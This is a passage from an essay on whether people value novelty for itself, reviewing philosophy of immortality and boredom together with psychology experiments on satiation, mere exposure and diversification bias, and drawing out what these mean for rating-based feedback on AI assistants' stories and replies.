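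Removing boredom alone would also not be enough to produce the thought experiment's future of pure repetition. A mind that still valued real discoveries would have a reason to seek new experiences, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. Friendship between people who change and learn would bring some novelty too. One would have to remove these values as well, or suppose that the mind cares about them much less than about its favourite experience. Much of what people value in novelty may therefore come from other things they value, such as learning. Single ratings would still be inadequate, but they would be missing whether the person learned anything, as well as whether the experience was different.

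### Whether pleasures run out

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, asked what would happen to a person who gets bored and never dies. His example was EM, a character in a Karel Čapek play who takes an elixir at 42 and stays that age for 300 years. By then she finds everything joyless, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams argued that this was not just her bad luck. If her character stays the same, eventually everything that could happen to her and make sense to her will already have happened. If it changes enough for her to find new things worthwhile, it is unclear why the woman of 42 should look forward to that later life.

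In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), the Polish translation of a 1994 essay, Fischer replies that Williams seems to look for one activity that could absorb someone forever. An endless life could mix friendship, love, art, study and physical pleasure, even if each would become tedious alone. Fischer also sees a double standard in requiring an endless life to be satisfying at every moment, when people think an ordinary life worth living despite long stretches of boredom or even pain.

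His most useful distinction here is between pleasures that exhaust themselves and pleasures that people want to repeat. Someone with a fear of heights may climb Mount Whitney to prove that she can, feel deeply satisfied and never want to climb a mountain again. A fine meal or a beautiful piece of music can be just as satisfying, but most people will want it again, though not necessarily right away. Suppose she rates both the climb and a meal ten out of ten. An assistant planning her year needs to know that she wants the climb once and the meal perhaps every month, which the identical ratings don't show. Models in which satiation wears off after a break fit the meal but not the climb.

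Other philosophers have looked for desires that never run out. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to understand the universe. It also describes a suggestion that people might forget having satisfied a desire and then satisfy it again. Forgetting separates the two views of novelty. A reader who has forgotten a detective story can enjoy it as if it were new. If she values the enjoyment, she loses nothing, but if she wants to keep finding out things she never knew, rereading the story gives her only the impression of doing so.

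Williams thought that a life of intellectual inquiry would not solve the problem, partly because a person wholly absorbed in it would lose herself, so it would not be clear that she was the one living forever. Fischer answers that being absorbed in something means paying attention to it instead of to oneself, and that the experience still belongs to the person who has it.

*Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) argues that the word "boredom" covers several different states, and that an endless life need not be boring on various readings of the term. Gorman defends a version of Williams's argument that avoids the charge of a double standard, but concludes that it supports only the weaker claim that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, though nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is more plausible than the claim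 that everyone must get bored, and it implies that whether an endless life becomes boring depends on the person.

None of these arguments settles whether novelty is an end in itself. EM's misery is a reason to avoid boredom, and a pill might prevent boredom as well as a new experience would. But the pill would not give her anything new to do, so someone who thinks her life would still lack something after she took it probably values novelty, or something close to it, for itself.

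### Comfort, stimulation and a rich life

In *The Joyless Economy* (1976), the economist Tibor Scitovsky made a related distinction between comfort, which comes from removing pain, effort and unmet needs, and stimulation, which comes from things that are new, surprising or challenging. He argued that pleasure often accompanies the change from discomfort to comfort, so people who are always comfortable miss some of that pleasure. He also thought that Americans bought too much comfort, partly because people have to learn the skills to enjoy many kinds of stimulation, such as serious music.

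For Scitovsky, novelty could be a means to pleasure and people could still choose too little of it. An assistant's users might prefer the familiar, easy answer in every comparison and end up with less enjoyment over a year. His diagnosis of American life was partly a matter of taste, but the mechanism he described doesn't depend on that diagnosis. A reader who has never learned to enjoy poetry will rate a good poem poorly, and an assistant that follows those ratings won't help her learn to enjoy it.

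More recently, the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate have proposed the psychologically rich life as an alternative to the happy life and the meaningful life. A psychologically rich life is full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things, though they can be unpleasant. In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), Oishi, Westgate and colleagues asked people in nine countries which of the three lives they would ideally want. Between about 7 and 17 per cent in each country chose the psychologically rich life.

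They also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans about their greatest regret, and what their lives would have been like without it. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer, rather than happier or more meaningful.

These answers suggest that a substantial minority want something that neither happiness nor meaning covers. They don't show how many people value novelty for itself, because someone who chose the happy life may want a good deal of variety in it, and someone who chose the rich life may care more about changes in perspective than about newness. Respondents were also imagining whole lives, and their answers may not match what they would choose day to day.

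### What follows for feedback

If people want novelty only because they enjoy it, history-conditioned comparisons and an assistant that plans ahead can in principle provide it. Ruth would then lose nothing if an assistant reused an old plot so skilfully that she never noticed.

If novelty is a means to learning, developers would have to measure what people know or can do afterwards rather than how much they enjoyed the experience. Someone may give a difficult book a low rating the night they read it, but think differently because of it a year later. And if variety is useful only for finding out which stories a user likes, an assistant should offer many kinds in the first month and fewer by the twelfth.

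If people value novelty for itself, enjoyment ratings can't fully capture that preference, even alongside a complete history of what they did. Sam rates his enjoyment of every detective story at 10 points and never tires of them, but he might still be dismayed to learn that he had read nothing else for ten years. Developers would have to ask him about the ten years as a whole. They would also have to check whether the stories really differed, since Sam can't report repetition he didn't notice. To separate a preference for novelty from a desire for enjoyment, developers could offer people a choice between two months they expect to enjoy equally, one varied and one not. Those who choose the varied month want something besides enjoyment, although that could be learning rather than novelty itself.

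People probably differ, so a single score is a poor guide whichever view is right. If 15 per cent of raters prefer a strange, demanding story and 85 per cent prefer a familiar one, an assistant that maximizes the score will give everybody the familiar one. The minority would do better if the assistant knew who they were. An assistant that forced variety on Carlsmith's friends because most people want it would not make them better off.

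## Experiments on how repetition changes enjoyment

The 4 points Ruth loses when she hears the same kind of story two nights running are invented, but psychologists and marketing researchers have measured real losses of this kind, mostly with food, songs and pictures. They have also found many cases where repetition makes people like something more.

### One song, nine times

In the usual experiment, people consume the same thing several times and rate their enjoyment each time. Researchers then compare these ratings with those of a group that gets some variety. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) ran this kind of experiment online with 106 people, who each picked three favourites from a list of 21 songs. Some then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard nine plays from a shuffled playlist of all three. In both groups, some people listened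 without a break and others waited a minute between plays. After each play they moved a slider between "I hated it" and "I loved it", and at the end they rated the whole experience.

Without breaks, people who heard the playlist enjoyed themselves more than people who heard only their favourite song, even though they liked two of the playlist's three songs less. A one-minute break between songs reversed this result. Enjoyment of the single song fell steeply when it played back to back, but showed no reliable fall when there were breaks. The groups were small, with only 20 people in the one that heard a single song without breaks, but the difference between playlist and single song was large both with and without breaks.

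Enjoyment recovers at very different speeds. In one experiment that Redden reviews, people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation. In another, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times and had barely recovered three weeks later. The second result is hard to explain with the satiation models, because even if nine tenths of the satiation carried over from each day to the next, only about 11 per cent would be left after three weeks.

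### Why enjoyment falls

Galak and Redden sort the causes of declining enjoyment into physiological feedback, perceptual changes and self-reflection. People who tire of a food usually give a physiological explanation, saying they are full. Redden doubts that this is the main cause. Liking for a food can fall within a couple of minutes, which is too fast for digestion to explain, and a new food can make people salivate again after a large meal. How much liking falls also has little to do with calories, and fullness can't explain why people tire of songs.

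Much of the evidence comes from research on sensory-specific satiety, a drop in how much a person likes a food they have just eaten, relative to other foods. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes how Edmund Rolls discovered it while recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus. The neuron responded to a sweet taste and stopped once the monkey had eaten its fill. It responded strongly again when Rolls offered the monkey a peanut, although he had expected such neurons to stop responding to all food by then.

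Rolls and colleagues studied the effect in people in 1981. In this kind of experiment, people taste and rate several foods, eat one until they want to stop, and then rate them all again. Liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others. According to Redden, it also falls for foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell, and the effect has hardly faded an hour later. He reports that people ate over 40 per cent more when each of four courses was a different food. *Sensory specific satiety* cites a 60 per cent difference in the amount eaten between a four-course and a single-course meal.

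Two perceptual processes probably contribute to the drop in enjoyment. In adaptation, the senses adjust to recent stimuli, so lemonade tastes less sweet after a few sips. In habituation, people pay less attention to something that doesn't change. Neither requires a person to remember what they ate. *Sensory specific satiety* reports that patients with amnesia still enjoyed a food less after eating it, even though they didn't remember eating.

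Self-reflection depends on what people remember, or think they remember. In an experiment that Redden describes, people looked at a photo of a beach for five minutes and then marked on a scale how much they had looked at it. The researchers had set the ends of the scale so that some people's answers came out high and others' came out low. People whose answers came out high enjoyed the photo less the next time, although everyone had looked at it for the same amount of time.

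Memory also helps to explain why people who tired of their favourite song were slow to enjoy it again. In *Variety Amnesia* (2009), Galak, Redden and Kruger found that people could recover by recalling the variety of other things they had consumed. Those who recalled other musicians they had heard during the three weeks enjoyed their favourite song as much as ever. Recalling variety had similar effects with food and friends, but people rarely do this unprompted.

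Redden concludes that satiation depends on more than a running inventory of the kind in McAlister's model. Two people with identical histories can enjoy the next item differently because they remember those histories differently. Even a developer's complete log of what someone has read would therefore omit part of what determines how much that person enjoys the next story.

### What counts as the same thing again

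How repetitive an experience seems depends partly on how people classify it. In *Reducing Satiation* (2008), Redden gave people the same assortment of jelly beans under different labels. Enjoyment fell more slowly when the labels named the flavour, such as "cherry" or "orange", than when every sweet was labelled "jelly bean". People also tired of nature photographs more slowly under headings such as "bird" and "beach" than under "animal" and "nature". Redden argues that specific categories slow this decline by drawing attention to the differences between items.

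Narrow categories don't always help, though. *When promoting similarity slows satiation* (2018) describes five studies with music, art and food. When the items were very different to begin with, looking for similarities slowed satiation, because people then saw them all as parts of one varied experience. This result and the benefit of narrow categories both fit the idea that people tire more slowly when they notice more variety.

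Even superficial variety can affect enjoyment. When people ate chocolates that differed only in colour, their liking fell more for the colour they had eaten than for the other colours. Changing the names in an old detective plot would not produce real novelty by Yudkowsky's standard, but it might still make the story more enjoyable.

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the marketing professor Barbara Kahn describes laboratory experiments in which people tired of something more slowly if they expected more variety later. She gives the example of someone who eats vanilla yogurt every day and has other flavours at home. If stories work the same way, promising Ruth a ghost story tomorrow could make her enjoy tonight's detective story more. The table that solved her problem earlier recorded only last night's story, so it would then have to include her expectations as well.

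In *Multi-Unit Consumption Structure and Its Influence on Hedonic Decline*, Kim (2023) kept the total amount constant and changed how it was divided into portions, for example by playing songs of five, four and three minutes or the reverse. Across five experiments and an analysis of archival data, enjoyment fell less when the portions shrank than when they grew. Kim's explanation is that people compare each portion with the one before, so shrinking portions feel like less in total.

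Rating things can also make people tire of them. Larson, Redden and Elder (2014), in *Satiation from sensory simulation*, found that people who had evaluated many pictures of food later enjoyed foods with a similar taste less, apparently because evaluating the pictures led them to imagine the taste. This makes it more likely that raters who supply preference data tire of stories when they judge many in a row, since they actually read the stories rather than just imagining them.

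### When repetition raises liking

Repeated exposure alone can also make people like something more. The classic evidence for this, called the mere-exposure effect, is in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1968). Zajonc told 72 people that the experiment was about pronouncing foreign words. Each person saw invented seven-letter words on cards for about two seconds each and repeated them after the experimenter. Some words appeared only once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. Different people saw different words at each frequency, so a few pleasant-sounding words couldn't produce the result.

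The experimenter then said that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess, on a seven-point scale, whether each one meant something good or bad. The list included two words they had never seen. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. In a second experiment, people only looked at characters that resembled Chinese ones, and the same happened for all but one character.

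The ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten adds about as much as going from ten to a hundred. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. Ten more exposures barely raise someone's rating of a word they have already seen a thousand times. By the same reasoning, seeing a familiar stock phrase again in an AI model's reply should barely raise a reader's rating of it.

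Two other experiments measured enjoyment more directly than by asking people to guess whether a word means something good. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, 21 people gave higher liking ratings to melodies they had heard 32 times than to melodies they had never heard, although hearing a melody two or eight times made no clear difference. Redden describes an experiment in which people who ate an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week came to like it more.

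Repeated exposure doesn't always increase liking. *The Psychologist* reports on an experiment in which people saw 24 faces, some more often than others, and later rated them along with 24 new ones. The team followed methods that had produced the effect before, but found substantial evidence against any effect of repetition. In one of the experiments in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 students at the University of Vienna liked portraits no better after seeing them repeatedly.

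Researchers who pooled 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically follows an inverted U, rising at first and then falling with repeated exposure. This held for all kinds of visual material but not for sounds. According to earlier work summarized in *Headlines win elections*, the gains in liking are reliable after about ten exposures, and for some kinds of material liking starts to fall with 30 or more.

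### What decides the direction

A common explanation for the inverted U is that learning increases enjoyment while boredom reduces it. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a version in which people like something more as they learn that it is harmless, then get bored with it. Learning about it can also be rewarding in itself. People learn simple things faster, so they should get bored with them sooner. Redden likewise expects a complicated piece of music to stay enjoyable for longer than a simple one, but says that researchers have not tested this widely. Complexity alone does not predict the effect of repetition, since the mere-exposure effect tends to be weaker for paintings than for other pictures.

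The evidence for spacing repetitions is stronger. *When twice is better than once* reports that people came to like items more when they reappeared after several others, but not when they appeared twice in a row. One explanation is that people find a familiar item easier to take in and mistake this ease for liking. If they have just seen the item, the ease doesn't surprise them, so they don't make that mistake. Galak and colleagues found no such rise for the songs they tested, but a gap between repetitions prevented most of the decline in enjoyment.

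The effect of repetition also depends on how much people like something at the start. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), people smelled the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, while unpleasant and very pleasant ones stayed the same. Ratings of the very pleasant odours may have had less room to rise.

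The disagreement may come partly from how researchers measure liking. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that mere-exposure studies usually show people something repeatedly and ask for ratings afterwards, while fatigue studies ask people to judge it again and again. A thumbs-up button under every reply invites repeated judgment, as the fatigue studies do. If constant judging speeds up boredom, a user who rates every reply might tire of an assistant sooner than one who just uses it.

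*Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) finds that, with repetition, enjoyment stays flat for some people, falls steadily for others, and drops quickly for a third group. A person's pattern with one thing predicts their pattern with the same thing later and with something new. Some real people therefore resemble Sam, who never tires of detective stories. A developer who has seen how quickly someone tires of one kind of story could reasonably guess how quickly they would tire of another.

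### What a first rating gets wrong

A first rating is too high for things people tire of and too low for things that grow on them. Suppose a catchy story gives 8 points of enjoyment on first hearing and one point less each time after, while an odder one starts at 6 and gains half a point each time. A rater who hears each story once will usually choose the catchy one. By the third hearing, the odder story is ahead by 7 points to 6, and over five hearings it gives 35 points in total, compared with 30 for the catchy one.

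No single correction for repetition would fix both errors. Subtracting a point from every repeated story would correct the estimates for the catchy one but make those for the stranger one worse. A developer needs to know how liking for each story changes with repetition, which even an accurate first rating doesn't show.

Two things can get the same first rating even if people tire of one faster. Redden describes an experiment in which people tired of chocolates more slowly when the chocolates were available only for a limited time. Their enjoyment was no different at the start, so a researcher who measured it only then would have concluded that limited availability had no effect.

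If, as the results with odours suggest, very pleasant things gain little from repetition and mildly pleasant ones gain more, then picking whatever gets the highest first rating will tend to pass over the things that would gain the most. Nobody has shown this for stories or conversations, but it would be simple to test by asking people to rate a set of poems on the first reading and again on the tenth.

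### From snacks and songs to text

Little of this research used text. The closest example is *Headlines win elections*, which showed people fictitious news headlines about political candidates and found that exposure affected how they voted. This suggests that the mere-exposure effect works with written material, but liking a candidate more is different from enjoying a headline after seeing it many times.

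Most of the experiments also repeat exactly the same thing, which an assistant rarely does. *Changing the Tune* is closer to what an assistant's users experience, because it repeated an emotion across several pieces of music. As listeners heard more pieces expressing one emotion, their liking for music with that emotion fell, but their liking for music with a contrasting emotion did not. Their liking for the two kinds of music did not differ after one or two pieces, but clearly differed after eight. Together with the results on foods that share a flavour, this is fair evidence for McAlister's idea that people tire of attributes as well as items.

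Some causes of satiation probably apply less to an assistant's text than others. Physical fullness doesn't apply to reading, and perceptual adaptation is likely to be weaker for words on a screen than for a strong taste. But Redden thinks reflection on past consumption can affect nearly any experience, over any length of time. Such reflection seems the most likely cause of boredom in someone who uses an assistant once a day. That person would tire of a turn of phrase because they remember seeing it many times.

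Rereading a text also differs from eating more of the same food. A detective story depends on the reader not knowing who did it, so a second reading loses some of its appeal. A difficult essay may become clearer each time, which should make it more like Zajonc's unfamiliar words. For many tasks people give an assistant, such as fixing a spreadsheet, enjoyment hardly matters and a familiar format may help. In a conversation, the user supplies half of the material, so the topics change even if the assistant's manner stays the same. Studies that follow people using AI for weeks are needed to find out whether they get used to that manner.

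The rates of decline are the least safe results to generalize, because most of these experiments last less than an hour. *Savoring Satiety* notes that researchers have tried to produce long-term satiety by giving people less varied diets, with inconclusive effects on weight. Since an effect this well established within a single meal is hard to demonstrate over months of eating, a developer can't use nine plays of a song to predict how quickly someone will tire of an assistant's stories over a year.

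## How the way of asking changes the desire for variety

If a developer asks people how much variety they want instead of measuring it, the answer depends on how the developer asks. When people choose several things at once for later, they usually pick more variety than when they choose one thing at a time, and they often end up with more than they want.

### Three snacks for three days

In 1990 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson had people choose a snack for each of three days. Some picked all three in advance, while others picked one on each day. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) reports that 64 per cent of those who chose in advance picked three different snacks, compared with 9 per cent of those who chose day by day. Simonson and a colleague later saw a similar pattern in families' yogurt purchases. The more yogurt a family bought at once, the more varied its choice,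 and large purchases often included unusual flavours that the family never bought separately.

Read and Loewenstein called this the diversification bias and tested whether it really is a bias. They offered six snacks, including Snickers bars, peanuts and tortilla chips, to 378 students, in seven groups, whose classes met once a week. When students chose for all three weeks at the first class, 45 per cent picked three different snacks. When they chose week by week, only 8 per cent did, and 46 per cent took the same snack every time.

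The study used some of its other groups to test whether the planners had a good reason to want variety. If they were unsure which snacks they liked, tasting each one beforehand should have made them choose less variety, but it didn't. If they wanted to learn what the snacks were like, the promise of samples straight after choosing should have had the same effect, but it made no reliable difference. The study also tested whether the students who chose week by week wanted variety too but lost track of what they had eaten. Students who knew from the start that they would choose three times, and who could see their earlier choices, picked no more variety than the others who chose week by week.

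Two further results suggest that the planners expected to get bored faster than they really would. Some students chose one snack twice and another once. If they didn't care about the order, the snack chosen once should come in the middle a third of the time. It did for 28 per cent of those who chose week by week, but for 65 per cent of those who planned ahead, as though they expected to need a break from the repeated snack. In the second and third weeks, the researchers also asked planners whether they would now prefer a different snack, though nobody could swap. Of the 37 who changed their minds, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. With six snacks to choose from, random changes would have increased variety more often than reduced it.

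### Shrinking time and grouping choices

Read and Loewenstein offer two explanations. One is time contraction, in which people treat long gaps as if they were short. A student who eats a chocolate bar has probably stopped being tired of chocolate a week later, but when she chooses for three weeks on one form, she imagines eating three bars in quick succession. In their model, people respond to only a fraction $\lambda$ of the real gap. If $\lambda$ is 1, they judge the gap correctly, and if it is 0, they choose as if they were going to eat everything at once.

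Suppose Ruth hears stories only on Sundays and her boredom halves each day. As before, almost none of it is left after a week, so four Sundays of detective stories are worth nearly 40 points. If she plans the month in advance and treats the week between stories as if it were one day, she expects the second detective story to be worth 6 points and asks for a ghost story instead. Her month of alternating stories is worth 36 points, almost 4 fewer than a month of detective stories, even though alternating was her best plan for four consecutive nights.

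If people choose too much variety because they overlook the gap between snacks, drawing attention to it should reduce the variety they choose. Read and Loewenstein asked 122 graduate students to imagine choosing snacks for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Among students asked about weeks first, 43 per cent chose three different snacks for the weeks, compared with 26 per cent of those asked about days first, an order that made the longer gap obvious. A similar experiment with real snacks found a difference in the same direction, but it was not reliable.

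Read and Loewenstein's other explanation is choice bracketing, meaning that people treat choices differently when they face them together than when they face them separately. On this account, people tend to pick a mixture when choosing several items at once and their favourite when choosing only one. To test this without any difference in timing, Read and Loewenstein used two neighbouring houses on Halloween in 1993. Children could take Three Musketeers or Milky Way bars. Some chose two bars at one house, and others chose one bar at each house, less than a minute apart.

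All 13 children who chose two bars together took one of each. Only 12 of the 25 children (48 per cent) who chose one bar at each of two houses did so. That is about the share one would expect if the bars were equally popular and each child ignored the first choice when making the second. Satiation can't explain the difference, because every child left with two bars to eat later. The study was small, and the researchers assigned children mostly by the direction they were walking, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

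How choices are grouped can also matter. In another experiment that Read and Loewenstein describe, people planned their desserts for a week-long conference. They ordered 2.3 bread puddings on average when they planned the week as a whole, but 4 when the form divided it into weekdays and weekend.

### Which choices people enjoy more

To find out which way of choosing works better, researchers have to measure how much people like what they get. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), in *Which Is Better*, had people choose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. Those who chose both tracks at once were more likely to pick two different ones, but people most liked the sets with little variety.

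The same researchers also offered three gambles with different chances of winning and different average payouts. People who chose several at once took far more of the gambles with low average payouts than people who chose one at a time, and they enjoyed the experience less. Boredom is an unlikely explanation, because the gamble with the highest average payout remains the best however often someone plays it. People seem to mix their choices partly out of habit, even when mixing costs them money.

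*Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999) found that people switched to things they liked less even though they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. Switching didn't make the favourite more enjoyable by contrast. But when people looked back, they tended to rate varied sequences more highly, although they had enjoyed them less at the time. An assistant's user might therefore give higher daily ratings in a repetitive month but a higher overall rating to a varied one.

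In the working paper *A Variety of Effects*, Brown and Feinberg (2004) reanalysed one of these experiments, in which 59 people each chose and rated a song 20 times. Half the choices were from a list of three songs and half from a list of six. The longer list added three songs that the listener was known to dislike, yet people picked the best song 50 per cent of the time from the short list and only 35 per cent from the long one. Of the 59 people, 38 chose the worst song on the long list at least once. Brown and Feinberg suspect that people chose this way because the extra songs distracted them, not because they wanted variety.

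They also offer a reason why people remember varied sequences fondly. Their statistical model estimates that listeners enjoyed a given song about 12 points more, on a 100-point scale, when they had chosen it from the longer list. If people's memory of a sequence depends on how much they enjoyed the songs they chose, it could favour variety even though the longer list led to worse choices. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the reanalysis had no new measure of memory. The average ratings of the best song were also almost identical for the two lists, at 81 and 82, so the 12-point difference depends heavily on how the model corrects for the songs people didn't choose.

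Choosing one song at a time didn't always serve these listeners well. In the reanalysis, once people had heard a song more than a couple of times, they rated it lower but became more likely to choose it again. Although some of this is probably just people returning to songs they like, it is a reason not to assume that people always choose best in the moment.

### How closely the items follow one another

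In the earlier song experiment, a one-minute break was enough to make people enjoy repeats of their favourite song more than a playlist. Galak and colleagues also tested whether people allow for such breaks when they plan. They asked 70 students to fill a ten-place playlist from nine pieces of classical music, either in advance or one piece at a time. With two-minute breaks between pieces, the students who planned in advance chose more variety and enjoyed the music less than those who chose as they went. Without breaks, the two groups chose about the same amount of variety and enjoyed the music about equally.

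They then had students make slideshows of 16 pictures from a collection of 12 beach photographs, with gaps of 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The analysis covered 138 students. Those who planned in advance chose about the same amount of variety whatever the gap, while those who chose as they went along chose less variety as the gap grew. The planners also enjoyed their slideshows less, and the difference was clear at gaps of 60 and 90 seconds. On a scale from −4 to +4, the planners' average was about −0.1 and the others' was 1.3. The evidence on enjoyment is stronger than the evidence on variety, because the overall effect of the gap on variety fell just short of statistical significance.

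People therefore seem to judge their need for variety fairly well when one item immediately follows another, but to overestimate it when there are breaks. How long the break must be to matter probably differs a lot between beach photographs and dinners. Galak and colleagues cite a study in which Dutch participants ate pasta with the same curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks and clearly tired of it. They also expect the bias to be weak in people with strong habits. A person who drinks coffee every morning is unlikely to plan tea for next Monday just for variety.

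### Expecting to be bored

People also overestimate how bored they will get when they have no choice to make. Read and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell in which people ate yogurt while listening to the same piece of music on seven consecutive days. At the start, they predicted they would like both much less by the end. But they liked the yogurt more on the last day than on the first, and their liking for the music fell less than they had predicted.

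*Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) tested such predictions in seven studies with 3,356 people. In the first three, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, and others did it again. The predictions were too low every time, even where enjoyment did fall.

O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, describes the museum study in more detail. Researchers stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit in Chicago with incubating chicks and a display about cloning. Everyone rated the first visit. The researchers then asked some visitors to predict what going straight back in would be like, and had the others do it. People expected the second visit to be duller, but those who made it enjoyed it as much as the first.

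O'Brien's explanation is that people can easily replay what they noticed the first time but can't imagine what they missed. Two of the studies support this. The error depended on how complex the material was, and the new details people discovered when they repeated it partly explained the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment. A rich story may therefore be better on a second reading than its reader expects, while a short joke probably has less left to discover.

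This mistake can cost people money. Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy* describes a study in which people watched a short virtual walking tour of a city. Given a choice between repeating the tour and seeing a new city, 92 per cent chose the new city. Most were willing to give up part of their pay, 12 per cent on average, to avoid the repeat. In the two studies of such choices, people enjoyed the repeat at least as much as the new option. In The Citizen's *You're more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, however, O'Brien says that the new option is often better.

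Of these experiments, the ones on conversation may be the most relevant to AI assistants. In *Keep Talking*, Kardas, Schroeder and O'Brien (2021) brought strangers together in five experiments with 1,093 participants. After a few enjoyable minutes, people expected their enjoyment to fall as they kept talking, but it stayed level or rose. They had underestimated how much they would find to talk about. Their predictions improved when the researchers first asked them to imagine the conversation in detail. In one experiment, people also chose to spend less time talking, and more time alone, than would have maximized their enjoyment.

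These conversations were with people, who had their own lives to talk about. A user who expects to get bored with an assistant may make the same mistake and overlook topics that will come up later. But if the assistant keeps using the same phrases and structures, the user may have less to discover than with a new acquaintance, and could be right to expect boredom.

### A defence of planning for variety

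Some dispute that people who plan for variety are making a mistake, since they may not know what they will want next week and a mixed supply lets them decide later. *Choosing an n-Pack of Substitutable Products* (Fox, Norman and Semple, 2014) presents a mathematical model of a shopper who first picks a set of products and then decides at each meal which one to use.

A mixture of stories can be worth more than two of the same kind, even to a reader who never tires of either kind. Suppose she has two stories for two evenings, and each evening her mood makes each kind of story worth either 10 or 4 points, with equal and independent odds. Two detective stories give her 14 points on average. If she has one detective story and one ghost story, she can read the one that suits her better on the first evening, which is worth 8.5 points on average. The remaining story is worth 7 on average, for a total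 of 15.5, or 1.5 more than two detective stories. But if she has to fix the order in advance, the mixture is also worth only 14.

In the classic snack experiments, students chose each snack in advance for a particular day, so picking a mix didn't let them follow their mood. They may have been applying a rule that works well at home, where someone can keep a mix of flavours and choose one when they want it. If so, their choices were a mistake in the experiment but would be much less of one in everyday life. Tasting the snacks first doesn't rule out this explanation, because a sample today doesn't tell people what they will want in two weeks.

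Fox and Semple (2024), in *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, tested the idea with a large choice experiment, two smaller ones that followed people over time, and household yogurt purchases. Their theory predicts that people who eat yogurt more slowly will buy more variety, and the purchases fit this. If people bought variety mainly to avoid boredom, we would expect faster eaters to buy more of it, since they have more reason to get bored with a flavour. Fox and Semple conclude that their results fit sensible planning under uncertainty rather than the diversification bias.

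Uncertainty can also produce variety that nobody particularly wants. *New model explains why we overestimate our future choices* (2008) describes how researchers compared computer simulations of snack choices with undergraduates' real choices. They attribute much of the extra variety to randomness, because people are less sure how much they will like a brand later than how much they like it now. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, if one snack leads another by two points, three independent choices include both snacks about 31 per cent of the time. If extra uncertainty cuts the effective lead to one point, the figure rises to 59 per cent.

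Uncertainty alone does not easily explain why so many planners put the different snack in the middle. They would have reason to prefer that position if they expected to need a break, but not if they were only hedging or making noisy guesses about the future. So the students probably did overestimate how bored they would get, even if some of their variety was a reasonable response to not knowing what they would want.

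The case for a mixed supply is also weaker for an assistant than for a fridge. Yogurt has to be in the fridge before anyone can choose it, but an assistant can write whichever kind of story the user asks for that evening, so the user can choose late without planning a varied month. This benefit disappears if the assistant picks the story itself, or if its stories are so alike that asking for a different kind changes little.

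### Comparing single responses and whole sets

Per-response feedback can understate the wish for variety because it treats each choice separately. Adding the user's history helps but may not be enough, as Ruth's case with a repetition loss of 1.5 points showed. Students who could see their previous snacks still mostly chose the same ones again, which could mean that they wanted little variety or that they simply took their favourite each time.

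Comparing whole sets can lead to the opposite error, overstating the desire for variety. A rater who reads seven stories in an hour and compares them with another seven may be bored by a repeated plot because she read the stories back to back. A subscriber who gets one story every Sunday may never feel that boredom. If the rater only skims the sets and imagines reading them over seven weeks, she may make the same error through time contraction, treating the gaps between stories as shorter than they are. And if she judges each set after finishing it, her memory may favour the varied one even if she enjoyed it less while reading.

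The way the options are listed also affects how often people choose variety. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* reports an experiment in which 755 people divided three five-cent donations between two charities. Among those who chose from the four possible combinations, 56 per cent gave to both charities. Others saw the same combinations listed in every possible order, which made eight options, six of them mixed. In this group, 67 per cent gave to both, although the order made no difference to either charity.

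The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which 605 people chose bouquets of three roses. Fifty-three per cent picked a bouquet of one colour when choosing from the ten possible colour combinations, compared with 35 per cent when choosing from all 27 arrangements. The researchers suggest that people with no strong preference may take the range of options as a hint about what is normal, and that random variation in their choices also contributes. A developer who shows raters mostly varied sets could therefore make variety look more popular than it is, while showing mostly repetitive sets could make it look less popular.

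Winet and O'Brien (2023) found in eight experiments with 5,889 people that the appeal of something new depends partly on whether people think an opportunity is about to end, as with the last dessert before a diet. A rater choosing "the final story of the month" may therefore want a different story than she would mid-month.

Which error matters more depends on how someone uses the assistant. A user who asks for twenty product names in one sitting reads them back to back, so a rater who judges the whole list at once is in much the same position. If the user gets a story every Sunday instead, a rater who judges all the stories at once would probably favor too much variety. Telling raters when each story would arrive should reduce this error, since the students chose less variety once they noticed that the snacks were a week apart. Some of the error is likely to remain, because the Halloween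 children mixed their bars even though there was no time gap to misjudge.

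## Variety in everyday life, markets and recommendation platforms

Bank statements, sales figures and viewing histories record what people did over months, so researchers don't have to rely on people's predictions of how bored they will get. But people who live more varied lives also differ from others in income, health and temperament, and these differences may explain a link between variety and happiness. Randomized experiments avoid that problem, though few run for more than a few weeks.

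### How far people adapt

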